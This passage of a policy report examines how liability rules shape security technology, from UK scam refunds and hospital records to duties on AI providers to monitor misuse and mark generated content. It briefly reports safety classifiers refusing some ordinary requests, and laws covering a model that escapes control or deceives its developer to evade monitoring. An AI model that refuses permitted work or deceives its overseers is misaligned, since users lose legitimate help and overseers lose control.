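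That margin could disappear once international scams are counted. The rule does not cover them, and losses on them rose by £39m between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase by pushing scams abroad, and if scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the net result lies between a loss of £4m and a gain of £8m. Neither range includes the cost of delaying honest payments, which the regulator had earlier estimated at £6m to £25m a year. But scams might well have grown without the rule, in which case it prevented more than these figures show.

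Banks dispute that fraud has fallen. According to Seers, industry data show APP losses rising 19% in 2025, to £576.4m. Those data count claims when a bank closes them, while Frontier Economics counted scams when they happened. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 claims concern payments made before the rule. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, replies that the same reporting delay makes data based on payment dates incomplete. So the fall is fairly well established for scams that victims notice within six months, but unknown for investment scams.

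The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims recovered £316m, or 88% of the money in eligible claims, over the rule's first 18 months. Quarterly repayments reached a record £72.6m in early 2026. The 88% excludes claims that banks judged ineligible. As a share of all scam losses, repayment ranged from 21% at one firm to 94% at another, although differences in record-keeping and in the types of scam explain some of the gap.

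### Do repaid customers become careless?

British bankers told Anderson in the 1990s that automatic refunds would bring huge numbers of false claims. American banks already had such a rule, and false claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year. The objection is harder to answer for scams, because victims make the payments themselves, could often have prevented the loss, and may ignore the bank's warning if they expect a refund.

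The regulator sees no sign that the prospect of a refund has made customers less careful, and points out that banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution. That figure is weak evidence, since banks told Frontier Economics that the caution test is hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless. One firm used it to reject more than a quarter of its claims, while others never used it. A January 2025 survey is more persuasive. It found that only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed, and people cannot take risks because of a refund they have never heard of. The survey will become less reassuring as more people learn about the rule.

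Confirmed false claims made up 0.5% of claims by value, though a few firms suspect there were others they can't prove. So far, the rule seems to have changed banks' behaviour much more than their customers'.

### Duties beyond the banks

Banks also object that they pay for frauds that begin elsewhere. About 30% of fraud by value starts on online platforms and 31% through calls and texts, according to the regulator. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) calls for tougher duties on the largest platforms. The regulator plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use, and its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the repayment policy for December 2026.

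Singapore already includes telecoms firms in its Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024. The framework covers phishing, in which a criminal poses as a real organisation and tricks someone into entering bank details on a fake website. Banks must send immediate alerts about payments, delay risky actions for 12 hours after a customer sets up a new security token, and run software that detects when someone is rapidly emptying an account. Telecoms firms must filter text messages for known malicious links and accept branded messages only from authorised senders. A bank that has failed in a duty repays the victim. The telecoms firm pays if only it has failed, and the victim bears the loss if both have met their duties.

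The British rule is close to strict liability, while Singapore's resembles negligence with a published list of precautions. Once a Singaporean bank has bought everything on the list, it gains nothing under the framework by buying a better tool. The framework also doesn't help victims of scams who knowingly sent the money. But telecoms firms in Singapore have to pay for filters, and blocking a fake text message may well cost less than recognising the payment that follows it.

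Australia passed a law in 2025 that provides for anti-scam duties on digital platforms as well as banks and telecoms firms. The duties are backed by large fines, but the law does not provide for automatic refunds. Britain could instead make platforms pay part of each refund and let them choose their own tools. It would then need a reliable way to trace a scam to the advert or message that started it. Splitting the cost between two banks is much easier, because the payment record identifies both.

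## Hospitals, brokers and implant makers: measured effects of legal rules on technology

Britain's repayment rule covered every bank at once, which makes its effect on fraud hard to isolate. A rule that covers only some firms is easier to study, because economists can compare changes at those firms with changes at similar firms it doesn't cover over the same years, and treat the difference as the rule's effect. This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which is always open to some doubt.

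Research on hospitals, stockbrokers and makers of medical implants supports several theoretical predictions. A duty to prove good internal controls raised spending on technology, while rules that turned electronic records into evidence lowered it. An exemption for firms that used encryption led more hospitals to buy it, but there was no sign that they lost data less often. In the implant industry, suppliers left the market because they feared liability.

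### Medical records as evidence

Arlen showed in theory that a firm may avoid tools that produce evidence against it. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology*, tested a similar idea in American hospitals. Electronic medical records help staff treat patients, but they also log who opened or changed a record and when. In one malpractice case, a patient left quadriplegic by surgery first blamed the surgeon. The lawsuit's focus shifted to the anaesthetist after the electronic records cast doubt on whether he or she had been present throughout.

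Between 1996 and 2007, 13 states introduced rules that explicitly covered electronic documents in discovery, the stage before a trial when each side must hand over relevant documents. Until then, opposing lawyers had often agreed to leave electronic material out. Miller and Tucker followed 3,712 hospitals from 1994 to 2007 and compared adoption of electronic records before and after each state's rule with adoption in states that had no rule at the time. In an average year, 3.3% of the hospitals without electronic records signed a contract for them. The rules cut that rate by 1.1 percentage points, or one third.

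Several checks make it more likely that the rules caused the fall in adoption. Adoption did not drop in the three years before a rule took effect. Hospitals also bought less software for entering doctors' orders, which creates similar evidence, while their purchases of financial software, which does not create such evidence, did not fall. The effect was about 50% larger in states with unusually high malpractice payouts for errors that electronic records could document or prevent.

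In states without the rules, hospitals facing high payouts of this kind were slightly more likely to buy electronic record systems. A hospital can use good records to defend itself, so it has reason to want them as long as it controls who sees them. American banks bought cameras for their cash machines for a similar reason.

The main weakness of the estimate is that ten of the 13 rules took effect in 2006 or 2007, the last two years of the data. When Miller and Tucker dropped Illinois and Texas, which had adopted their rules much earlier, the estimate stayed about the same but became less certain. States might also have adopted the rules for reasons that affected hospitals in other ways. Miller and Tucker think this unlikely, because they trace the rules mainly to lawsuits in finance. But the rules came with press coverage and training for lawyers, so the estimate includes the effect of that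 publicity.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in adoption came from fear that the records would be used as evidence and how much from the cost of handing them over. Industry specialists told Miller and Tucker that computer and forensic experts add 50% to the cost of assembling a legal team for a malpractice defence. Small hospitals cut adoption the most, which a fixed cost would explain at least as well as fear. A standard format for handing over records would reduce the cost but not the fear. The same distinction matters for AI agents' logs, which may also be used in court.

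The study covers purchases, not how hospitals used the systems afterwards. Some hospitals that bought electronic records reportedly kept paper duplicates or paid for custom software that limited what went into the legal record. The rules may therefore have created a small market for tools that reduce disclosure.

### An exemption for encryption

Most American states require a firm to tell customers when it loses their personal data. By the end of 2008, 26 states had waived this duty if the data were encrypted, even if the thief also had the key. The waiver is a safe harbour tied to a single tool. Security software companies lobbied for broad exemptions of this kind, and sellers of encryption mentioned them in their marketing.

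Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. Some states' breach laws excluded hospitals, which provided a check. If the exemption for encrypted data led hospitals to adopt encryption, it should have had no effect on hospitals the law did not cover.

| State breach law | Hospitals using encryption before the law | After the law |
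|---|---|---|
| Covers hospitals, exempts all encrypted data | 38% | 52% |
| Covers hospitals, no blanket exemption | 50% | 54% |
| Excludes hospitals, exempts all encrypted data | 47% | 54% |
| Excludes hospitals, no blanket exemption | 50% | 58% |

Encryption adoption rose most where hospitals could benefit from the exemption. Miller and Tucker estimate that the exemption made hospitals 11 percentage points more likely to use encryption, after allowing for other differences between them.

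Encryption did not reduce publicised data loss. In an average year, volunteers searching news reports and government records found breaches at 1.9% of hospitals. Hospitals with encryption were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have such a breach than otherwise similar hospitals without it. Hospitals with more to lose may be keener to encrypt, so Miller and Tucker also estimated the effect of only the encryption that the exemption had prompted, and found an increase of 1.5 percentage points.

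An increase that large would roughly double a hospital's risk, and it is hard to attribute to the software itself. Miller and Tucker suggest that hospitals may encrypt less thoroughly when they do it for a legal reward than when they want to protect their data. Encryption also doesn't prevent misuse by employees who are allowed to read the data. The increase came from lost equipment and fraud, with no clear change in thefts. Staff may have taken less care of laptops they believed to be safe, though Miller and Tucker call this speculative. In 2006, a thief stole a nurse's laptop containing details of 28,400 patients of a Detroit hospital. The data were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

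The main objection is that publicised loss is a poor measure of harm. A stolen laptop may hurt no one if nobody can read its data, so encryption could have reduced the total harm even as the number of reported losses rose. Breach laws also expose losses that would otherwise have stayed secret. However, the estimate was still 1.2 points after Miller and Tucker excluded cases that came from official state databases. Another uncertainty is that the survey recorded whether hospitals used encryption but not how widely.

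The exemption had the same flaw as the American rule on chip cards. A hospital qualified by encrypting its data, even if it controlled access poorly. Several states used a narrower exemption that did not apply if the encryption key was also compromised, which at least gave firms a reason to protect their keys.

### Brokers that had to prove their controls

In 2014, after several large Ponzi schemes and the collapse of the broker MF Global, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tightened its rules for brokers that hold customers' money and investments. Managers at these firms now had to state that they had effective controls for keeping customers' assets separate and holding enough capital, and they needed records to prove it. Brokers that pass customers' assets on to another firm did not have to make this statement.

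*RegTech*, by Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues, compared the covered brokers, which held customers' assets, with other brokers from 2010 to 2017. The main sample has 3,086 brokers, about 5% of them covered, but technology data are available for fewer firms. The covered brokers became 16% more likely than the others to install their first enterprise resource planning system, which combines a firm's accounts, operations and staff records and leaves a clear audit trail. They also used 19% more servers, and their IT budgets grew by 24%. They hired more technical compliance staff, with no clear increase in hiring of traditional compliance staff. This fits Arlen and Kraakman's view that outsiders can judge machines better than they can judge human diligence.

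The covered brokers also bought tools the rule did not require, such as software for managing communications with customers. Charoenwong and colleagues explain this with a calculation. Suppose the basic system costs $3m, and an extra tool that depends on it costs $2m and brings in $4m. Without the rule, a firm would have to spend $5m to earn $4m, so it buys neither. Once the rule forces it to buy the basic system, it can earn $4m by spending another $2m, so it buys the extra tool too. The firm ends up $1m worse off, instead of the $3m it would lose with the basic system alone.

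The probability that a covered broker received at least one customer complaint in a given year fell by 4.4 percentage points relative to the other brokers. Across all brokers in the sample, that probability was about 10%. Most complaints were about how staff dealt with customers, for example by recommending unsuitable investments, which the new rule did not address. The savings in damages were small, and at smaller brokers the increase in IT spending was more than ten times the damages they avoided.

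Covered brokers' annual profits fell by about a third of their previous average, an amount equal to 14% of their earlier net capital (a regulatory measure of a firm's financial cushion). Almost all of the burden fell on firms outside the largest tenth. Those firms' IT budgets rose by 29%, while the largest firms' rose by a statistically insignificant 4% and their profits barely changed. Larger brokers that already had good technology roughly doubled their rate of acquisitions in 2014, and the number of covered brokers fell in the areas where they employed the most people. A duty with high fixed costs can therefore leave vendors with fewer but larger customers.

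The comparison is imperfect because covered brokers are much larger than the rest, although the result for software holds among firms matched on size and products. The fall in complaints is harder to interpret. It began in 2014, which is early for systems that typically take about a year to install, though some firms had started in 2013. Regulators and auditors may also have watched the covered firms more closely. But complaints reported by regulators did not change at brokers serving ordinary investors, and the distance between a broker and its auditor made no difference.

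Complaints mentioning fraud, forgery, theft or similar wrongs, about a tenth of the total, did not fall either. Charoenwong and colleagues take this as further evidence that auditors were not responsible, since auditors would care most about such cases. But these are also the complaints closest to the scandals that led to the rule. The study shows that the duty led brokers to buy technology and probably improved customer service, but provides no direct evidence that customers' assets became safer.

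### Suppliers that left the implant market

Firms can also respond to liability by abandoning a line of business. Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant and had earned a few thousand dollars from the product. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40m.

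Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In a January 1993 letter, which Galasso and Luo reprint, DuPont told its customers that it would do the same within about a year because of "unpredictable and excessive costs".

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) uses a small model to explain why suppliers left instead of raising their prices. Suppose the most that each implant maker would pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let *l* be the supplier's expected liability per unit, and ignore production costs. At a price *p*, the supplier earns (*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* = (1 + *l*)/2. Without liability, the price is 0.5 and half of the implant makers buy. If *l* is 0.5, the price is 0.75 and a quarter buy.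 Once *l* reaches 1, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves. DuPont lost little by leaving, because it sold the same materials to much larger industries.

To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with those for other medical devices, using 46,645 patents from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits had started. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. Patenting of the materials did not fall, so the decline in innovation occurred among implant makers even though their suppliers faced the lawsuits.

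Implant makers might have cut research for other reasons, such as falling demand from worried patients or fear of being sued themselves. To test this, Galasso and Luo compared American firms with foreign firms, which faced the same patients and courts when they sold in the United States but could more easily buy materials abroad. American firms' implant patents fell significantly more. Some firms may have moved their research from implants to other devices, which would exaggerate the gap, but they estimate that this explains at most 17% of it.

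In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo offer this as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the law's effect. They expect AI and robotics could face similar problems, because many start-ups in those fields may depend on large suppliers with little to gain from risky customers.

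Liability instead encouraged innovation when it fell on the people who use safety tools. In *Punishing Robots* (2019), Galasso and Luo review their earlier work on states that capped the damages doctors might owe for patients' pain and suffering. Patents for medical devices fell by 15% on average after a cap, and by more in fields where patients sue most often. The likely reason is that doctors who faced smaller damages had less reason to use devices that help them avoid mistakes, such as monitoring and diagnostic equipment.

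This evidence is more relevant to detection tools than the implant case is. A doctor who may have to pay for a mistake has a reason to buy a monitoring device, just as a bank that must refund fraud victims has a reason to buy fraud-detection software. DuPont, by contrast, could not have bought anything that would have made Vitek's implants safe.

Galasso and Luo (2026) found in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that after patients sued device makers themselves over a type of device, both those firms and their competitors introduced fewer new products of that type. But their patenting did not slow down, and Galasso and Luo conclude that the lawsuits seem to have led firms to develop safer devices.

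## Misuse monitoring: who must watch how AI models are used

People misuse AI models to write scam messages, break into computers and make sexual images of children. The provider, the firm that builds or supplies the AI system, is often well placed to notice because most customers send their requests to its servers, where it can examine them. American law requires banks to look for wrongdoing in the payments they handle, but it generally does not require AI providers to look for misuse. The rules in force in December 2026 mostly require providers to publish safety policies and report a few kinds of serious incident, and let them decide how closely to watch their customers.

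### How providers find misuse

Most monitoring starts with classifiers, models or filters that score requests and answers for signs of a particular kind of misuse. If the score is high enough, the system blocks the answer or flags the conversation. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, in tests, adding classifiers raised the share of attempts to obtain forbidden help that were blocked from 14% to more than 95%. The classifiers also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and led to the refusal of an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

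A single request often looks harmless, so providers also search for patterns across an account, or across several accounts that seem to belong to the same person. Analysts then read flagged conversations and decide whether to warn the customer, close the account or tell the police. Some providers publish reports on the cases they find. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It had closed the accounts and notified the organisations affected. Such reports show that providers do look for misuse, but they are a poor guide to how much goes unnoticed because providers choose which cases to publish.

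The largest providers build most of their classifiers themselves because they have the models and the data, and can spread the cost over an enormous number of requests. They are more likely to use outside suppliers for specialised tools. OpenAI, for instance, checks uploads with technology from Thorn, a non-profit that sells child-safety software. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses someone else's model, has less reason to build its own tools. It can buy a filter or use a free one, such as the moderation classifier OpenAI offers developers or one of several that Meta has published for anyone to download. These free tools probably limit what independent vendors can charge for a basic filter.

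AI providers have weaker commercial reasons to look for misuse than email companies had to filter spam, because spam annoyed the email companies' own customers. The victim of an AI-written scam is usually not the provider's customer, and the scammer may be a paying subscriber. Providers presumably do much of their current monitoring because they fear scandal, new regulation and lawsuits.

### What the law requires in late 2026

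| Source of the duty | Must the provider look for misuse? | Must it report? | Must it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier law, in force | No | Critical incidents, within 15 days of discovery | Safety framework and reports on new models |
| New York's frontier law, from January 2027 | No | Critical incidents, within 72 hours | As in California |
| Illinois's frontier law, from January 2027 | No | Critical incidents, within 72 hours | As in California, with the framework due from 2028 |
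| EU AI Act and its code of practice | It must monitor the model after release, and may do so by analysing use | Serious incidents | Summaries of safety documents, where necessary |
| American negligence law | Only indirectly, through the threat of damages | No | No |
| FTC inquiries | No | Only in answer to the FTC's demands | No, but published claims must be true |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | No | Yes, once it knows of the material | No |

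The three state laws cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, describes the laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

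The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500m to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it responds to incidents, but monitoring customers is not one of them. If a developer chooses to include monitoring in its framework as a precaution, it has to carry it out, because the law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks.

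The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a penalty of up to $1m for a first violation, such as breaking a promise in the framework, and up to $3m for later ones. A firm that promises to scan every request therefore takes on a risk that a vaguer competitor avoids. New York slightly reduces this incentive to be vague by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach.

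The duty to report incidents is narrow. It mainly covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. The duty also covers deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model) or from loss of control, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. None of the three laws requires a report if a criminal directs a model step by step to steal $50m, or for most cases in providers' own threat reports.

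The deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same test. All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent danger to life. A developer that never studies its logs may never learn the facts that trigger a deadline, whereas a bank can be punished for missing what it had reason to suspect, and even for wilful blindness.

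The penalties are unlikely to prompt much investment in monitoring. A fine of $1m is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500m threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest firms. New York's penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which gives developers less reason to avoid reporting. But New York's act preserves victims' existing rights to sue, so developers, unlike banks, gain no protection from lawsuits by reporting.

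Employees who report problems could make it riskier for developers to stay silent about them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employees who use it and brief directors every quarter. California also protects whistleblowers, but New York's act does not. Illinois is the only one of the three to require outside audits. The governor signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so nobody yet knows how well these measures work.

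In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. Ziosi adds that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. That seems right, and the problem starts inside the companies, which have to keep records before a regulator can check them.

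The European Union comes closest to requiring providers to monitor how their models are used. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to track and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to comply, and under its Measure 3.5 signatories monitor their models after release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission's AI Office explained how usage analysis can be part of this monitoring, since it complements tests done before release.

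The word "can" leaves providers a choice. The measure also suggests other methods, such as collecting feedback from users. Its purpose is to find out how risky the model is, which may not require catching individual wrongdoers. At the same meeting, participants discussed clauses under which a provider could consider deploying a less safe model if its competitors did so first. The AI Office replied that providers could use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. European fines are much larger than American ones, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €10bn could owe €300m.

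Negligence law applies in the United States without any new statute. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* quotes Ryan Calo, a law professor, who thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to show that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard to do while there is no agreed standard for reasonable monitoring. But Anat Lior, another law professor, says courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

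Lior's point is less helpful to victims of misuse. Someone who loses money to a scam seldom knows whether the scammer used AI, let alone which company's, so in the model of monitoring, *p*, the chance that the firm has to pay, is close to zero. *p* is higher when the user is also the victim. OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or public nuisance, and in such cases the user's family may well have the chat records.

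The FTC's inquiries could produce a firmer duty to monitor misuse. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. It could bring a deception case against a provider that advertised monitoring it did not carry out, but not against one that had promised nothing. The FTC has also treated weak data security as an unfair practice, and it could take the same view of weak misuse monitoring. So far it has only demanded information, which does not reward providers for looking for misuse or keeping records of it, since a provider with fewer incident files has less to hand over.

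### Child sexual abuse material: reporting without searching

American law requires online services that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline, a national hotline run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). AI companies follow this rule too. Providers must report the material as soon as reasonably possible and preserve it for a year. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1m after that. But the statute expressly does not require providers to monitor their users or search for the material.

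One reason is the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. If Congress ordered companies to search private messages, courts might treat the companies as government agents and exclude what they found from criminal trials. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that NCMEC counted as a governmental entity. Banks are in a different position because the Supreme Court decided in 1976 that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records. A general duty to search people's conversations with AI models could face the same problem as a duty to search private messages, depending on whether courts find that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in those conversations.

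Many providers voluntarily search for illegal images, usually by hash matching. A hash is a string of numbers that a program calculates from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so image-matching tools use hashes that stay similar when an image is slightly altered. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft developed with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009, converts a picture to a small greyscale version, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes in each part. Copies of different sizes therefore produce similar numbers. The provider compares these numbers with hashes of images that analysts have already confirmed as illegal, without needing to hold those images, and treats a close enough result as a match.

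Like Content ID, hash matching finds only known files, so providers need classifiers to find newly generated images, and usually people to check the results. Classifiers make more mistakes, and a mistake here can lead to a police investigation of an innocent customer.

Reports from AI companies have risen steeply. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 in the first half of 2024. The company attributed the rise to greater capacity for reviewing content, new image-upload features and user growth. The figures therefore depend as much on how thoroughly OpenAI searched as on how often people misused its products. A provider that did not search could report almost nothing and still comply with the law.

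A large number of reports can also be of little use. NCMEC received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it had gathered to train AI models. NCMEC could not act on Amazon's reports because the company had not told it where the images came from. Takáts's model of banks that report too much describes a similar problem.

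The statute works as well as it does partly because the material is illegal no matter who holds it, so a provider that finds a match rarely has to consider the customer's intent. Most other misuse of AI depends on intent. A question about a software flaw may come from a thief or from the engineer who has to fix it, and a duty to report every such question would produce a huge number of false positives.

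### Provider or deployer?

If the law made someone pay for harm from AI, it would often have to choose between the firm that developed the model and the organisation or professional using it. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses that choice mathematically for false output, or "hallucinations". In the paper, monitoring means an expert checking the AI's advice before acting on it. Detecting misuse is a different task, but some of the reasoning applies to both.

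In the model, an expert such as an architect chooses between a safe course and a risky one that earns more but may harm a third party. The AI recommends one of them. Its recommendation is right if its information is sound, but no better than a coin toss if it has hallucinated. The expert can pay to check whether it has.

Suppose an architect earns $10,000 more from an innovative design than from a standard one. The innovative design is unsuitable for half of all sites, and using it at an unsuitable site causes $40,000 of harm. The AI recommends it for 100 sites. The advice is sound for 80 of them and hallucinated for the other 20, and ten of the hallucinated recommendations turn out to be wrong. A check costs $1,000 per site and, for simplicity, catches every hallucination. The architect then uses the standard design at those 20 sites.

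| Over 100 recommendations | No checks | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Architect's extra earnings | $1m | $800,000 |
| Harm to others | $400,000 | $0 |
| Cost of checking | $0 | $100,000 |
| Architect's gain if the architect pays for harm | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| Architect's gain if the developer pays for harm | $1m | $700,000 |

An architect who is liable will check the AI's work, which leaves society $100,000 better off. If the developer is liable instead, the architect saves money by trusting the AI blindly. The architect could still check to protect their reputation, but in this example only if the reputational damage from each harmful design would cost them more than $30,000.

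In the model, however, making the architect liable removes the developer's only reason to invest in accuracy, because customers cannot see how much it has invested. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the operator liable can be desirable only if it induces checking and the benefit of the checks outweighs the loss of accuracy. If the AI improves until only five of the 100 recommendations are hallucinations, the checks still cost $100,000 but save just $50,000. The architect would then stop checking regardless of who was liable, so the developer should pay. The best rule may therefore change as the technology improves.

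Partial improvements in AI or in experts' skills can also cause harm. Experts may stop checking a more accurate AI while checks are still worthwhile, and the developer may spend less on preventing errors if experts get better at spotting them. A compromise would make the developer liable unless the expert had neglected a duty to check. Courts would then need proof that the expert checked, which could create demand for tools that record checks.

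For misuse, the closest equivalent of the architect is a deployer, such as a company that runs a chatbot on another firm's model. The deployer knows its customers and can filter their requests. Making the deployer liable makes sense if it would then monitor those customers and notice misuse that the provider misses. If it only passes requests along, the provider is probably the better party to hold liable.

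Criminal users won't check anything, because they intend the harm. De Chiara and colleagues discuss a 2005 model by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier that fits this case better, because it covers people who use a product to harm others. Making those users pay works well if they have enough money and everyone can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. If they can't pay in full, it may be worth making the manufacturer cover the shortfall. Most online scammers can't be found or don't have assets to pay damages, so under that rule an AI provider could have to cover nearly the whole loss.

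### Could liability discourage looking?

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main legal basis for claims against AI developers, mostly because it is flexible and takes account of the benefits that risky activities bring to others. But he also argues that imposing liability after harm occurs is in some respects perverse. Society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models, since few outsiders have the knowledge or access to do so, yet developers who expect lawsuits have reason to investigate and disclose less. He thinks no change to the liability rules can fully solve this problem, so he wants regulation before harm occurs, with a government body or neutral experts empowered to ensure that developers investigate properly.

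The mechanism resembles the one Arlen describes for corporate crime. Suppose misuse of a model will cause $20m of harm, and a $2m study of usage would let the developer halve it at no further cost. Without the study, victims can prove carelessness for 10% of the harm, so the developer expects to pay $2m. With the study, the harm falls to $10m, but the developer's files help victims prove carelessness for 60% of it. The developer then expects to pay $6m in damages and $2m for the study, so it is $6m better off without the study, even though the study would have prevented $10m of harm.

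Defenders of tort law can reply that this is an argument against negligence more than against liability. A strictly liable developer would pay $20m without the study and $12m with it, so it would have a financial reason to do the study. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI. But the reply assumes that victims can prove the model caused their loss. If they need the developer's records to prove that too, the same problem arises under strict liability.

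Negligence law can sometimes punish ignorance too, because a court can decide that a careful developer would have investigated. Calo expects negligence to push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, as he says it has in computer security. Ramakrishnan proposes that victims should be allowed to take a case to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime, or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety. A developer would then gain less from having no records. In the example, the developer would pay for the study if victims could otherwise recover more than 40% of their losses. The proposal fits a model that misbehaves on its own better than one that follows a criminal's instructions.

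Hospitals bought fewer electronic record systems once courts could demand the records, which supports Ramakrishnan's concern. AI providers still publish threat reports that a plaintiff could use against them, so the deterrent cannot be overwhelming. But they began doing so when few victims had a realistic chance of winning a case. They may stop after a series of large verdicts, which is a good reason to pair any new liability with a duty to investigate.

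### Openly released models

All these duties are much harder to apply to open models, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot see users' requests and has no accounts to close. In the model of monitoring, *d(m)*, the share of harm that monitoring prevents, stays at zero however much the developer spends, so greater liability cannot lead it to buy monitoring tools. The developer may instead test the model more thoroughly, train it to refuse dangerous requests, or decide against an open release. DuPont faced a similar choice over jaw implants, which it could not make safe, and left the market.

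The state frontier laws cover open models above the computing threshold because they define deploying a model to include making it available for others to use, modify or copy. The developer has to publish a framework and report critical incidents, but it will probably learn of an incident from the police or the news. Ordinary liability law may also have gaps. Ramakrishnan lists open release among the activities that product liability law covers poorly, and he prefers negligence partly because its scope is wider.

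Someone other than the developer can often monitor how an open model is used. Many businesses run open models on a cloud company's servers, where either the business or the cloud company could filter the traffic. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an AI agent on an open model in the cloud, and the agent then harms another company. Lior would usually put the main responsibility on the leading AI developers, and some on the firms that host or deploy a model if their choices contributed to the harm. For misuse of an open model, it seems better to put the main responsibility on the host or deployer, since the developer cannot monitor that use and they can.

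Nobody can monitor a person who runs an open model on their own computer. A strict duty to monitor, imposed on providers that see their customers' requests, would push some wrongdoers towards open models and add a cost that developers of open models avoid. The amount of protection lost to this switching would depend on how far open models lagged behind the providers' models.

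## Provenance: the duty to mark AI-generated content

The European Union and California now require AI providers to mark what their systems produce so that other people can recognise it. These marks supply provenance, meaning information on where content came from and whether AI made or altered it. A provider can comply without looking for wrongdoing. That task falls to others, such as a newspaper that doubts a photograph or a school that doubts an essay, and they need both the mark and a tool that reads it.

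Both sets of rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Their impact is easier to see than that of most AI laws because researchers had already counted the marks on AI images and OpenAI had a text watermark it had chosen not to release.

### Marking before it was compulsory

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content*, tested 50 widely used image generators. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then inspected the files, ran the watermark detectors they could find and read the providers' documentation. Nineteen systems, or 38%, used some form of machine-readable mark.

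| Type of system | Tested | With a machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Run by the company that developed the model | 10 | 8 |
| Built on access to another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Open models on the hosting site Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Apps and websites offering existing models under their own brand | 15 | 3 |

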